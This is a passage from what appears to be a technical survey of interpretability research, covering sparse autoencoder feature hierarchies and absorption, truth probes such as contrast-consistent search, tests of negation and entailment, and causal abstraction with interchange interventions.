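A reader who sees two active features can combine their labels without needing a third feature, so this matters less than whether the overlap of the two features fits the combined concept. For "leading space" and "capital letter", the overlap had an F1 above 0.7 in 36% of the SAEs. For a letter combined with either of those forms, the figure was 7%, and for a first letter combined with a second letter it was close to zero.

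Errors in the individual features explain much of this. If two features each fire on 80% of the tokens they should, and their misses are independent, they fire together on only 64% of the tokens that have both properties. For letters combined with forms, the F1 of the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the F1 of the worse feature.

Starting from the features gives a similar result. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as chance would predict, and had a language model write a rule for each overlap. The rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs, while combining the two features' own rules reached that score for only 7.5%.

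In one of the good cases, a feature for ancient peoples and places, such as Hadrian and Pompeii, overlapped with a feature for words meaning old or outdated. The shared tokens included "ancient" and "fossil", much as the labels suggest. But a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of arranging and sorting overlapped on verbs such as "insert" and "delete", so combining their labels would imply that "delete" is a form of "add".

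### Round trips and the reverse direction

If concepts and features corresponded one to one, mapping a concept to its feature and back should return the same concept. Zhang and colleagues mapped each feature back to the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of the feature's tokens. Only 0.3% of the concepts came back unchanged, while 37.5% came back as a broader concept and none as a narrower one.

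The result depends heavily on the SAE. Letters returned in 6% of cases overall, but about half of the letters returned in Top-K SAEs with about 4,000 features and 20 to 40 active per token. Across all 36 SAEs, about 180 of 58,608 attempted returns succeeded, and in these cases the concept and the feature each identify the other.

The SAE's own hierarchy is easier to describe in human terms. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens. For the Reuters and CNN features, this was a feature for news media. They tested such pairs with rules written by a language model. A pair passed if the general feature's rule matched the specific feature's tokens and the specific feature's rule did not match the general feature's other tokens.

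When the general feature fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs passed, so the specific feature was usually a kind of the general one. The pass rate fell to 32% for general features that fired on 1% to 10% of tokens, and to 3% for those that fired on more. No control pair passed. But the 70% comes from only 40 pairs, and 87% of the features included in another are included in one of the widest features, where inclusion means very little.

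Zhang and colleagues warn that this 70% isn't directly comparable with the 0.8% for human hierarchies. The two figures come from different sets of concepts, and the tests differ in difficulty. A language model can invent a description for almost any set of tokens, whereas a human concept has to match an existing feature.

Zhang and colleagues also set the thresholds by hand, checked only some of the alternatives, and added several analyses after seeing their first results. They tested the SAEs only on isolated tokens, so their results cover words and fragments, not mentions of cats in sentences.

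### The geometry of "corgi" and "dog"

A network may preserve more of a hierarchy than its SAE does. Park, Choe and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent a specific concept as a sum. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, explain the idea with breeds of dog. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector $u$ for what makes a dog a corgi:

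$$v_{\text{corgi}} = v_{\text{dog}} + u .$$

Each breed has its own $u$, and these vectors are the corners of a shape in a space with only a few dimensions. Suppose $u$ is at right angles to $v_{\text{dog}}$. Then

$$v_{\text{corgi}} \cdot v_{\text{dog}} = v_{\text{dog}} \cdot v_{\text{dog}} + u \cdot v_{\text{dog}} = \|v_{\text{dog}}\|^2 ,$$

so the vector for "corgi" extends exactly as far in the "dog" direction as the vector for "dog" itself. Any threshold that catches "dog" will also catch "corgi", and inclusion is part of the network's own representation.

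The positions of vectors don't show that later layers use the "dog" part of "corgi". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this kind of geometry to word co-occurrence. If that is right, the geometry could arise even in a network that never infers "it is a dog" from "it is a corgi".

### Absorption

This way of representing corgis also means that an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by losing the inclusion. Suppose $v_{\text{dog}}$, $u$ and the direction of every SAE feature have length 1. The SAE can rebuild the vector for "corgi" from a "dog" feature and a "corgi" feature, each with activation 1, for a total activity of 2, or from one feature that points along $v_{\text{dog}} + u$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature gives a smaller sparsity penalty, and in a Top-K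 SAE it leaves room for another feature. If the SAE uses the single feature, the "dog" feature fires on other dogs but not on corgis.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described this failure using the first-letter task that Zhang and colleagues later adopted. Absorption makes an inactive feature hard to interpret. If a "deception" feature is inactive, the model may be honest, or a more specific feature for one kind of deception may be active instead.

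To measure absorption, a researcher first finds the general SAE feature for a letter, or several features if it has split. A token counts as absorbed if a linear probe correctly predicts its first letter from the network's activations, none of those general features fires, and another active feature supplies a large part of the letter's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and Zhang and colleagues found the same. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features and 20 to 40 active per token, 22% to 32% of correctly read tokens were absorbed. No Top-K SAE with 160 or more active features per token exceeded 2.4%.

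Zhang and colleagues found one SAE feature taking over from another even though neither feature's concept contained the other's. The usual explanation assumes that the specific concept lies inside the general one, as "corgi" lies inside "dog". In the SAE they describe, the general feature for s missed 682 of the test tokens that start with s, and a single other feature accounted for 306 of those misses. That feature fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with s. Its concept, "st anywhere", therefore only overlaps with the general feature's concept, "s near the start".

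None of the 7,067 absorbing features examined lay inside the general feature, and 99.99% were incomparable with it. The 70% rule makes this less surprising, because a specific feature can't lie inside a general feature that doesn't fire on more than 30% of the specific feature's tokens, whatever the concepts are. About half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the letter, which is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the general feature fires.

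Allowing more active features reduces absorption, but at a price. These are the results for letters in Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features:

| Active features per token | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the general feature fires when a more specific one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the general feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which it fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

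With 640 active features, the inference from specific to general almost never fails, but the general feature covers about nine letters and its label is wrong most of the time. With 160, most of the inclusion remains and the general feature covers one letter on average, although more than half of the tokens that activate it start with something else. A researcher who reports only how often inclusion holds could rank the worst of these SAEs first.

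### SAEs designed for hierarchy

Researchers have also tried to build hierarchy into the SAE. Grandien and colleagues compared six types of SAE trained on image data and scored pairs of a general feature $p$ and a more specific feature $c$, whose activations on an image are $a_p$ and $a_c$.

- *Activation implication* is the probability that $p$ is active given that $c$ is active, $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$.
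- *Activation dominance* is the probability that $p$ is at least as strongly active as $c$ when both are active, $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$.
- *Conditional correlation* is the rank correlation between $a_p$ and the strongest activation among all the specific features under $p$, over the images where at least one of them is active.

Suppose a "tennis racket" feature has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs, and the more general "tennis" feature has activations of 3, 2 and 1. "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is, so activation implication is perfect. But the correlation is −1, because "tennis" activates less strongly as the racket gets clearer. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It would become ordinary absorption if "tennis" fell to zero on a fourth photograph with an even clearer racket.

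Five of the six SAE types don't come with a usable hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues built one by linking a specific feature to a general one whenever the general feature was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific one was, with cases weighted by the specific feature's activation. This guarantees high activation implication for these types, so the other two scores are more informative. The table gives the results for SAEs with about 6,100 features, trained on activations from the image model CLIP.

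| SAE type | What training adds | Features in the hierarchy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | nothing | 2,120 | sensible groups, but low dominance and correlation |
| EWG-SAE | separate groups of features with different sparsity penalties | 974 | no better than Top-K, and often slightly worse |
| ArchMSAE | reconstruction from nested parts of the dictionary | 1,012 | more consistent activations, but mostly abstract features |
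| ActMSAE | reconstruction at several nested levels of sparsity | 3,341 | the most consistent of the nested types, and the only one with many features below the second level |
| MP-SAE | features added one at a time to explain what is left over | 0 | similar features rarely fire together |
| H-SAE | specific features that can fire only under an active general one | 6,137 | consistent by design, but the hierarchy lacks meaning |

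Soft absorption appeared in every type that had a hierarchy. The average correlation was above zero, but each type had many groups with a negative correlation. Dominance is harder to interpret. Grandien and colleagues expect it only on average, because a model may be surer that a picture shows an egg than that it shows a chicken's egg. Their example also shows that the features under "chicken" in these hierarchies aren't all kinds of chicken, since they can include eggs as well as hens.

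Muchane and colleagues designed the H-SAE to follow the geometry of specific and general concepts, such as "corgi" and "dog". Each general feature has a small SAE that runs only when that feature is active and picks one specific feature. This guarantees activation implication, but it doesn't ensure that the specific features mean anything.

Grandien and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the images that activate the specific feature are more alike than those that activate the general one. This held for 94% of pairs in the human-made ImageNet hierarchy, compared with 50% expected for random pairs. It held for almost none of the pairs in the H-SAE. One general feature responded to scenes of nature and pollution, but the features under it had no clear connection to those scenes, and the images that most strongly activated one of them had nothing in common.

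Muchane and colleagues had reported much better results on text from Gemma 2-2B. For example, a general feature for marriage had specific features for divorce and engagement. Compared with a standard SAE, the H-SAE showed less absorption on the first-letter task and used more similar features for a sentence and its translation. The two studies differ in scale as well as data, since Grandien and colleagues used 361 general features and Muchane and colleagues used thousands. But the evidence for a meaningful hierarchy in text consists mainly of examples, which Muchane and colleagues chose from cases where the specific features were strongly active. Scoring the text version the same way as the image version would show whether these examples are typical.

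### The network or the SAE

Much of the evidence suggests that absorption comes from the SAE rather than the network. The probe for first letters recovered information from Gemma's activations that the SAE features represented unreliably. Absorption also varied with the SAE's width and sparsity while the network stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a more specific feature fired but the general letter feature did not, using Top-K SAEs with 20 active features. The general feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. The encoder had therefore detected the letter, but the limit on active features removed the general feature. Raising the limit slightly wouldn't be enough, since in SAEs with at least 80 active features the general feature typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th on such tokens.

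Grandien and colleagues also blame SAE training, because they found similar trends with three image encoders trained in different ways. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since the encoders could share a fault.

Some faults come from the network itself. Many of the tokens that a letter's feature missed were foreign words, such as Indonesian verbs starting with "ber". The network encoded their first letters only weakly, and no other feature had absorbed them. In one of the SAEs trained on CLIP, a general "pool" feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word. A better SAE would presumably reproduce the grouping, because the images are close together in CLIP's activations.

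A network's outputs can be compared with a human hierarchy without using an SAE. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) builds a table of objects and attributes from the probabilities a language model gives when filling in sentence patterns, then applies formal concept analysis to the table. Any table yields a lattice, so the lattice is evidence about the model only to the extent that it agrees with something external, such as a human taxonomy.

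Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, start from the human taxonomy instead. They assign a model's output probabilities to the most specific concepts, then sum them to get the probabilities of more general ones. Suppose a classifier gives maple a probability of 0.6, and oak and pine 0.2 each. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.37 bits. One level up, the uncertainty falls to zero because all the probability belongs to "tree". If the same probabilities went to an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up a level would not reduce the uncertainty. The size of the drop shows how far the model's confusions stay within human categories.

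Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small image classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, 74% of the uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people". But in about half of its mistakes, the classifier spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. With language models, they found that "lawyer" and "painter" often competed as answers to the same question about someone's profession.

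These confusions can't come from an SAE, because the method doesn't use one. But the method can't test inclusion. It calculates the probability of "tree" by adding up the probabilities of the species, so "maple" can never be more probable than "tree", even if the model would output that a maple isn't a tree. It also uses outputs as a stand-in for internal representations, so it doesn't show which features are responsible.

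The fault can also lie in the human hierarchy. The classifier often confused classes in "vehicles 1" with classes in "vehicles 2", two groups that are separate only because the makers of the dataset wanted exactly five classes in every group.

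## Whether negation and entailment between statements survive

A hierarchy of concepts relates "cat" to "animal", but people mostly reason with whole statements. A language model may have active features for "Paris" and "France" whether it is reading "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France" or "Paris is older than France". The list of active features could look much the same in all three cases, although each statement leads to different conclusions. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system with the concepts "kill" and "humans" active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

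To test inferences between statements, a researcher needs something in the network that corresponds to a statement's being true. The usual candidate comes from a truth probe, which reads from a model's activations whether the sentence it has just processed is true. If the probe's score $p$ behaves like a probability, then for any statements A and B,

$$p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A), \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le p(A), \qquad p(A) \le p(B) \ \text{ if } A \text{ entails } B.$$

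A entails B if B must be true whenever A is. "Paris is in France" entails "Paris is in Europe", so the second should never score lower than the first.

### Searching for truth by its logical shape

Training a truth probe on sentences labelled true or false requires already knowing which are true. Another approach starts from the logical relations. In a LessWrong post written for a team of six, Hänni proposes listing some concepts, writing down the relations between them, and searching the network for features that stand in those relations. Hänni compares this general method with Ramsification, a way of defining the terms of a theory. If a theory says that electrons have charge and cause lightning, "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes those claims as true as possible.

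The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher gives the model two texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and records its activations on each. Subtracting the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and likewise for the "No" texts, makes it harder for a probe simply to detect which word came last. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

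$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to one, and the second penalises giving both answers substantial probability. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is $(0.9 - (1 - 0.2))^2 = 0.01$ and the second is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the loss is 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to every text, and without the first, it could do so by giving 0 to every text. With both terms, those probes have losses of 0.25 and 1.

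If the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" instead, the loss is still 0.05. Training therefore can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and suggested that conjunctions could identify the correct reading without labels. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout preserves the rule for negation but breaks the rule for "and", because a true statement joined to a false one makes a false statement, which the swap would label true.

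CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly. It seemed that logical consistency might be enough to find the correct answers a model represents internally, even when the answers it gives are wrong.

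### Other features with the same shape

CCS works only if few features besides truth satisfy its constraint. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Take the property of having an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, then

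$$L = \big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \big[\min(h, 1-h)\big]^2 = 0 .$$

The proof does not show that a linear probe could read such a property from activations, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including several with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then classified the reviews no better than chance. The two other methods sorted the prompts by the random word, as did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values.

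In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice, whose opinion was again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, about classifying texts by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted Alice's answer on the texts where it differed from the correct one.

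The experiments with Alice are more worrying than the one with random words, because opinions have a logical structure. Someone who thinks a review is positive usually doesn't also think it is negative. Hänni proposes adding more rules to the search, such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B") and the full laws of probability, but had not tested this. The extra rules would exclude the property of having an even number of letters, because joining two statements with "and" can change it in ways unrelated to logic. They would still allow truth in a consistent work of fiction, where every statement is true or false and every valid inference holds. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar objection and add that "believed by most Westerners" may come close enough to pass too.

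### What it takes to be a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a good truth probe needs to meet several conditions at once. They propose four for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the state is logically consistent, extends to combinations of statements and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
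- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

Coherence is the most direct test of preserved inference. It covers material inferences as well as formal ones, since "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also doesn't require knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

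The use criterion tests how a statement affects the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher alters its activations so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model relied on that belief, it should now recommend something else.

Checks of accuracy and uniformity do not test inference, but they help rule out features that track something other than truth. For example, a feature that tracks what is true in a novel will be inaccurate wherever the novel departs from the facts.

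Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models met the accuracy condition well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects. Coherence, the condition closest to preserved inference, was only moderate, the weakest of the four results.

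### Negation

Early truth probes did poorly on sentences containing "not". Herrmann and Levinstein recall testing probes that other researchers had trained without such sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Models' answers could also be inconsistent. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2-70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?".

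A probe's failure on negated statements would show that the network lacks the inference only if the fault lies in the model rather than the probe. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negations of the same statements. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and counted anything above chance (0.5) as success. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

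Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to true affirmative statements, 0.8 to false ones, 0.7 to true negations and 0.6 to false ones. Its AUROC is 1 for affirmative statements and 1 for negations. But it gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.6, so it rates both as probably true.

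Whether a truth probe works on negated sentences depends on the layer as well as the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. This would happen if the early layers represented whether a city and a country belong together and "not" had no effect on the probes' scores. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same affirmative sentences also classified the negated ones well.

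Poulis and colleagues traced the change by comparing two directions, one along which negation reverses the order of true and false statements, and one that separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. Each accounted for about 33% at layer 12, and the second accounted for more than the first in later layers. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so some of the failures they found may come from reading the model partway through this change. Any claim that a network preserves negation therefore needs to specify the layer.

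### Conjunction, disjunction and counting

Probes seem to transfer more easily to combined statements. Poulis and colleagues found that, at layer 25, a probe trained on single facts about cities also worked well on two facts joined by "and". In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements beat chance on both "and" and "or" statements for all six topics, though they did better with "and" on three of them.

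These results don't show that the probes respond correctly to the words "and" and "or". Imagine a probe that ignores both words and averages the truth of the two halves:

| Halves | Probe's score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 1 | true | true |
| one true | 0.5 | false | true |
| both false | 0 | false | false |

The probe scores every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one, so its AUROC is 1 for both "and" and "or". But it gives "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" the same score as "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain", although only the second is true. Testing both kinds of sentence together, with a single threshold, would reveal this failure.

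Statements that require counting are harder, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which follows from five simple facts. Probes trained on single facts transferred poorly to such statements. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for five-city lists therefore carry some information about the right answer, but not along the direction that works for two-city lists.

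The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Their four models were all small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Entailment

Far less work tests whether probes respect entailment, and some tests of it are too easy to pass. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), a framework for checking the consistency of models' probabilities, includes the rule that if a Golden Retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a Golden Retriever is a mammal. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and only one breaks this rule. A model that assigned true and false at random would therefore pass 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule that exactly one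 of a statement and its negation is true. Accordingly, the framework's measure of how informative a rule is gives about 0.19 for the first and 1 for the second.

Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Schouten and colleagues that putting a premise before a sentence can change how a truth probe classifies it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) goes further by testing whether activations in small models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, indicate that a conclusion follows from its premises. A probe tested on argument structures absent from its training data had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%, while the model's own answers to the same problems were right 50% of the time.

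A probe might do well on such a test by recognising plausible conclusions without using the premises. This is hardest when a false conclusion swaps who did what to whom, as in "the dog chased the cat" for "the cat chased the dog". On these cases, a probe given only the conclusion scored 0.592, and one also given the premises scored 0.915. The activations therefore distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but the models' answers didn't reflect this, which looks like accuracy without use in Herrmann and Levinstein's terms.

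*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examines whether truth scores fit together as probabilities. It covers 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Probes gave each statement probabilities of being true, false and neither, and did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The paper treats such a conditional as true only if P is true, and as neither true nor false if x is false. The scores for x, P and the conditional are coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible combinations of x and P could produce them all.

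Exact coherence was uncommon, but the scores usually needed only small corrections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median correction was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the domain. This is encouraging, but the test only checks whether the scores obey the laws of probability, not whether they fit what the statements mean. For example, a probe could give "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" each a 0.9 probability of being true and 0.1 of being false. It could also give "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" a 0.85 probability of being true, 0.05 of being false and 0.1 of being neither. These scores are coherent because the laws of probability don't rule out a city being in two countries. To catch the mistake, a researcher has to supply the material inference from "in Sweden" to "not in Norway".

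Dies and colleagues also linked these scores to behaviour. They used each of the other statements the model didn't reject as x, and called a belief more stable the more of these statements kept its support from falling below a threshold. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than equally probable but more stable ones when someone repeatedly challenged the model in conversation. This is evidence that the measured relations between statements matter to a model's behaviour, though the correlation doesn't show that they cause it.

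Results from small models may not carry over to the strongest ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that outward inconsistencies are much less common in the most capable models. One such inconsistency would be giving an event a 60% chance but refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds. But consistent answers don't show which internal states produce them.

### Propositional interpretability

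Truth probes are one part of a larger project that Chalmers calls propositional interpretability. It aims to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so, wanting it to be so or giving it a certain probability. The central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. In Chalmers's example, a log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also record which earlier attitudes led to which later ones, and so give someone reading labels the inferences they want to know about.

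Existing methods provide only part of this. Researchers have trained a probe to read "there is a black tile on e4" from a network that plays the board game Othello, but this approach needs a separate probe for each statement and examples with known answers. SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but Chalmers rules out a separate SAE feature for every proposition. The number of possible propositions supports his view, since 1,000 people and 200 countries already give 200,000 statements about who lives where.

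A network therefore needs a way to bind concepts together. Chalmers points to 2024 work by Feng and colleagues, who used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name went with which country. Together, the probes let them recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe relied on the finding that the vectors for bound concepts share values in one part of the activation space. So far the method covers only simple, controlled settings.

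One objection to the project is that AI systems have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers replies that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a target for it, and that attitudes in this thin sense are enough to explain behaviour. Another objection is that what a state represents may depend on the system's surroundings, so activations alone can't determine it. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or accepting descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

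Entailment could make a complete log of attitudes infinite. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers proposes recording only the attitudes that are active or most significant, but this requires a way to decide which consequences of a belief matter.

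It is also hard to tell one attitude from another. Probes detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or suppositions. What someone can conclude from a statement depends on their attitude to it. Someone who believes that it is raining may conclude that the match is off, but someone who supposes it may conclude only that the match is off if it is raining. If a log recorded "it is raining" correctly but labelled a supposition as a belief, its reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the match.

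## Whether features act on one another as the concepts imply

Most of the tests so far measure a network's activations without changing them, so they can't show whether one feature's activity affects another feature or the output. To find out, researchers change part of the network's activity and check whether the effects are the ones the concepts imply.

### Why co-activation is not inference

Two features can fire together because of the data alone, as "cat" and "indoors" do when every cat in the photographs is indoors. If nothing in the network connects them, silencing "cat" will leave "indoors" unchanged.

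A connection between two features can also have no effect in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct weights between features in a small 18-layer language model. A substantial share of even the largest positive weights joined features that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so those weights probably never affect anything.

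Probes can detect information that a network never uses. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a simple network where this happens.

Causal influence between features doesn't have to run in the same direction as implication. "Cat" implies "animal", but a network might detect an animal first and then use the whiskers to narrow it down to a cat. Strengthening the "cat" feature would then have no effect on the "animal" feature, even though "animal" is active on every cat. So before running a causal test, a researcher has to specify which variable should depend on which.

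### Swapping one number in a sum

Geiger and colleagues explain the basic test with a network that takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then the third. A simple model of this method has one intermediate variable, $S = x + y$, and outputs $S + z$. The hypothesis is that some group of neurons, $L$, stores $S$.

To test this, the researcher uses an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6, then runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at $L$. The researcher then runs the base input again but replaces the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones. If $L$ stores $S$, the later layers now receive 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares this to debugging,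 where a programmer pauses a program on two inputs, copies a variable from one run into the other, and lets the program continue.

An output of 12 would be encouraging, but other hypotheses predict it too. The table shows what the network would output under different hypotheses about what $L$ stores, assuming the later layers add any remaining digits from the base input.

| What $L$ stores | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
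|---|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

Each digit of the source (4, 5, 6) is three more than the matching digit of the base (1, 2, 3), so swapping any pair of digits adds six, and the result cannot distinguish the hypotheses. With the source (4, 7, 9), the expected answer is different under each hypothesis. One swap is therefore weak evidence, and researchers run many. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source, few enough to try them all.

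Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. It needs a baseline because it can be above zero even if $L$ stores nothing the network uses. A swap then never changes the output, but the unchanged output is still correct when $x + y$ is the same in both inputs, which is true of 6.7% of the pairs. When the only possible answers are "true" and "false", an IIA of about 50% may be no higher than the baseline.

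*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests the example on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, the paper compares five hypotheses about what the network has summed so far: nothing, one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. It uses the task to show that a simple causal model can be only partly faithful to a network.

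### The commuting condition

Barbiero and colleagues required that translating and inferring give the same answer in either order. Causal abstraction extends this requirement to interventions. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the simple model and $\tau$ the translation from the network's states into the simple model's. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

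for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$ that has a translation. The left side says to set part $I$ of the network to the value $i$, run the network on $x$ and translate the result. The right side says to translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the simple model. In the adder, the left side means overwriting $L$ and reading the output, and the right side means setting $S$ to 9 and adding 3. Both should give 12.

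This condition is stronger than agreement on undisturbed runs. If a network stored $x + y$ but never used it, translating the stored value would give the right $S$ on every input. But changing the stored value would make the two sides of the equation disagree, because the network's output would stay at 6.

The simple model may leave out a good deal. In the adder, $S$ doesn't depend on $z$, but the activations at $L$ might still vary with $z$. Geiger and colleagues point out that this is allowed, provided the variation doesn't affect the answer. If it did, the effect would show up in the swaps.

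According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the simple model. Networks trained on complex tasks rarely reach a perfect IIA, so the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses IIA to measure how closely a simple model approximates a network.

### Distributed alignment search

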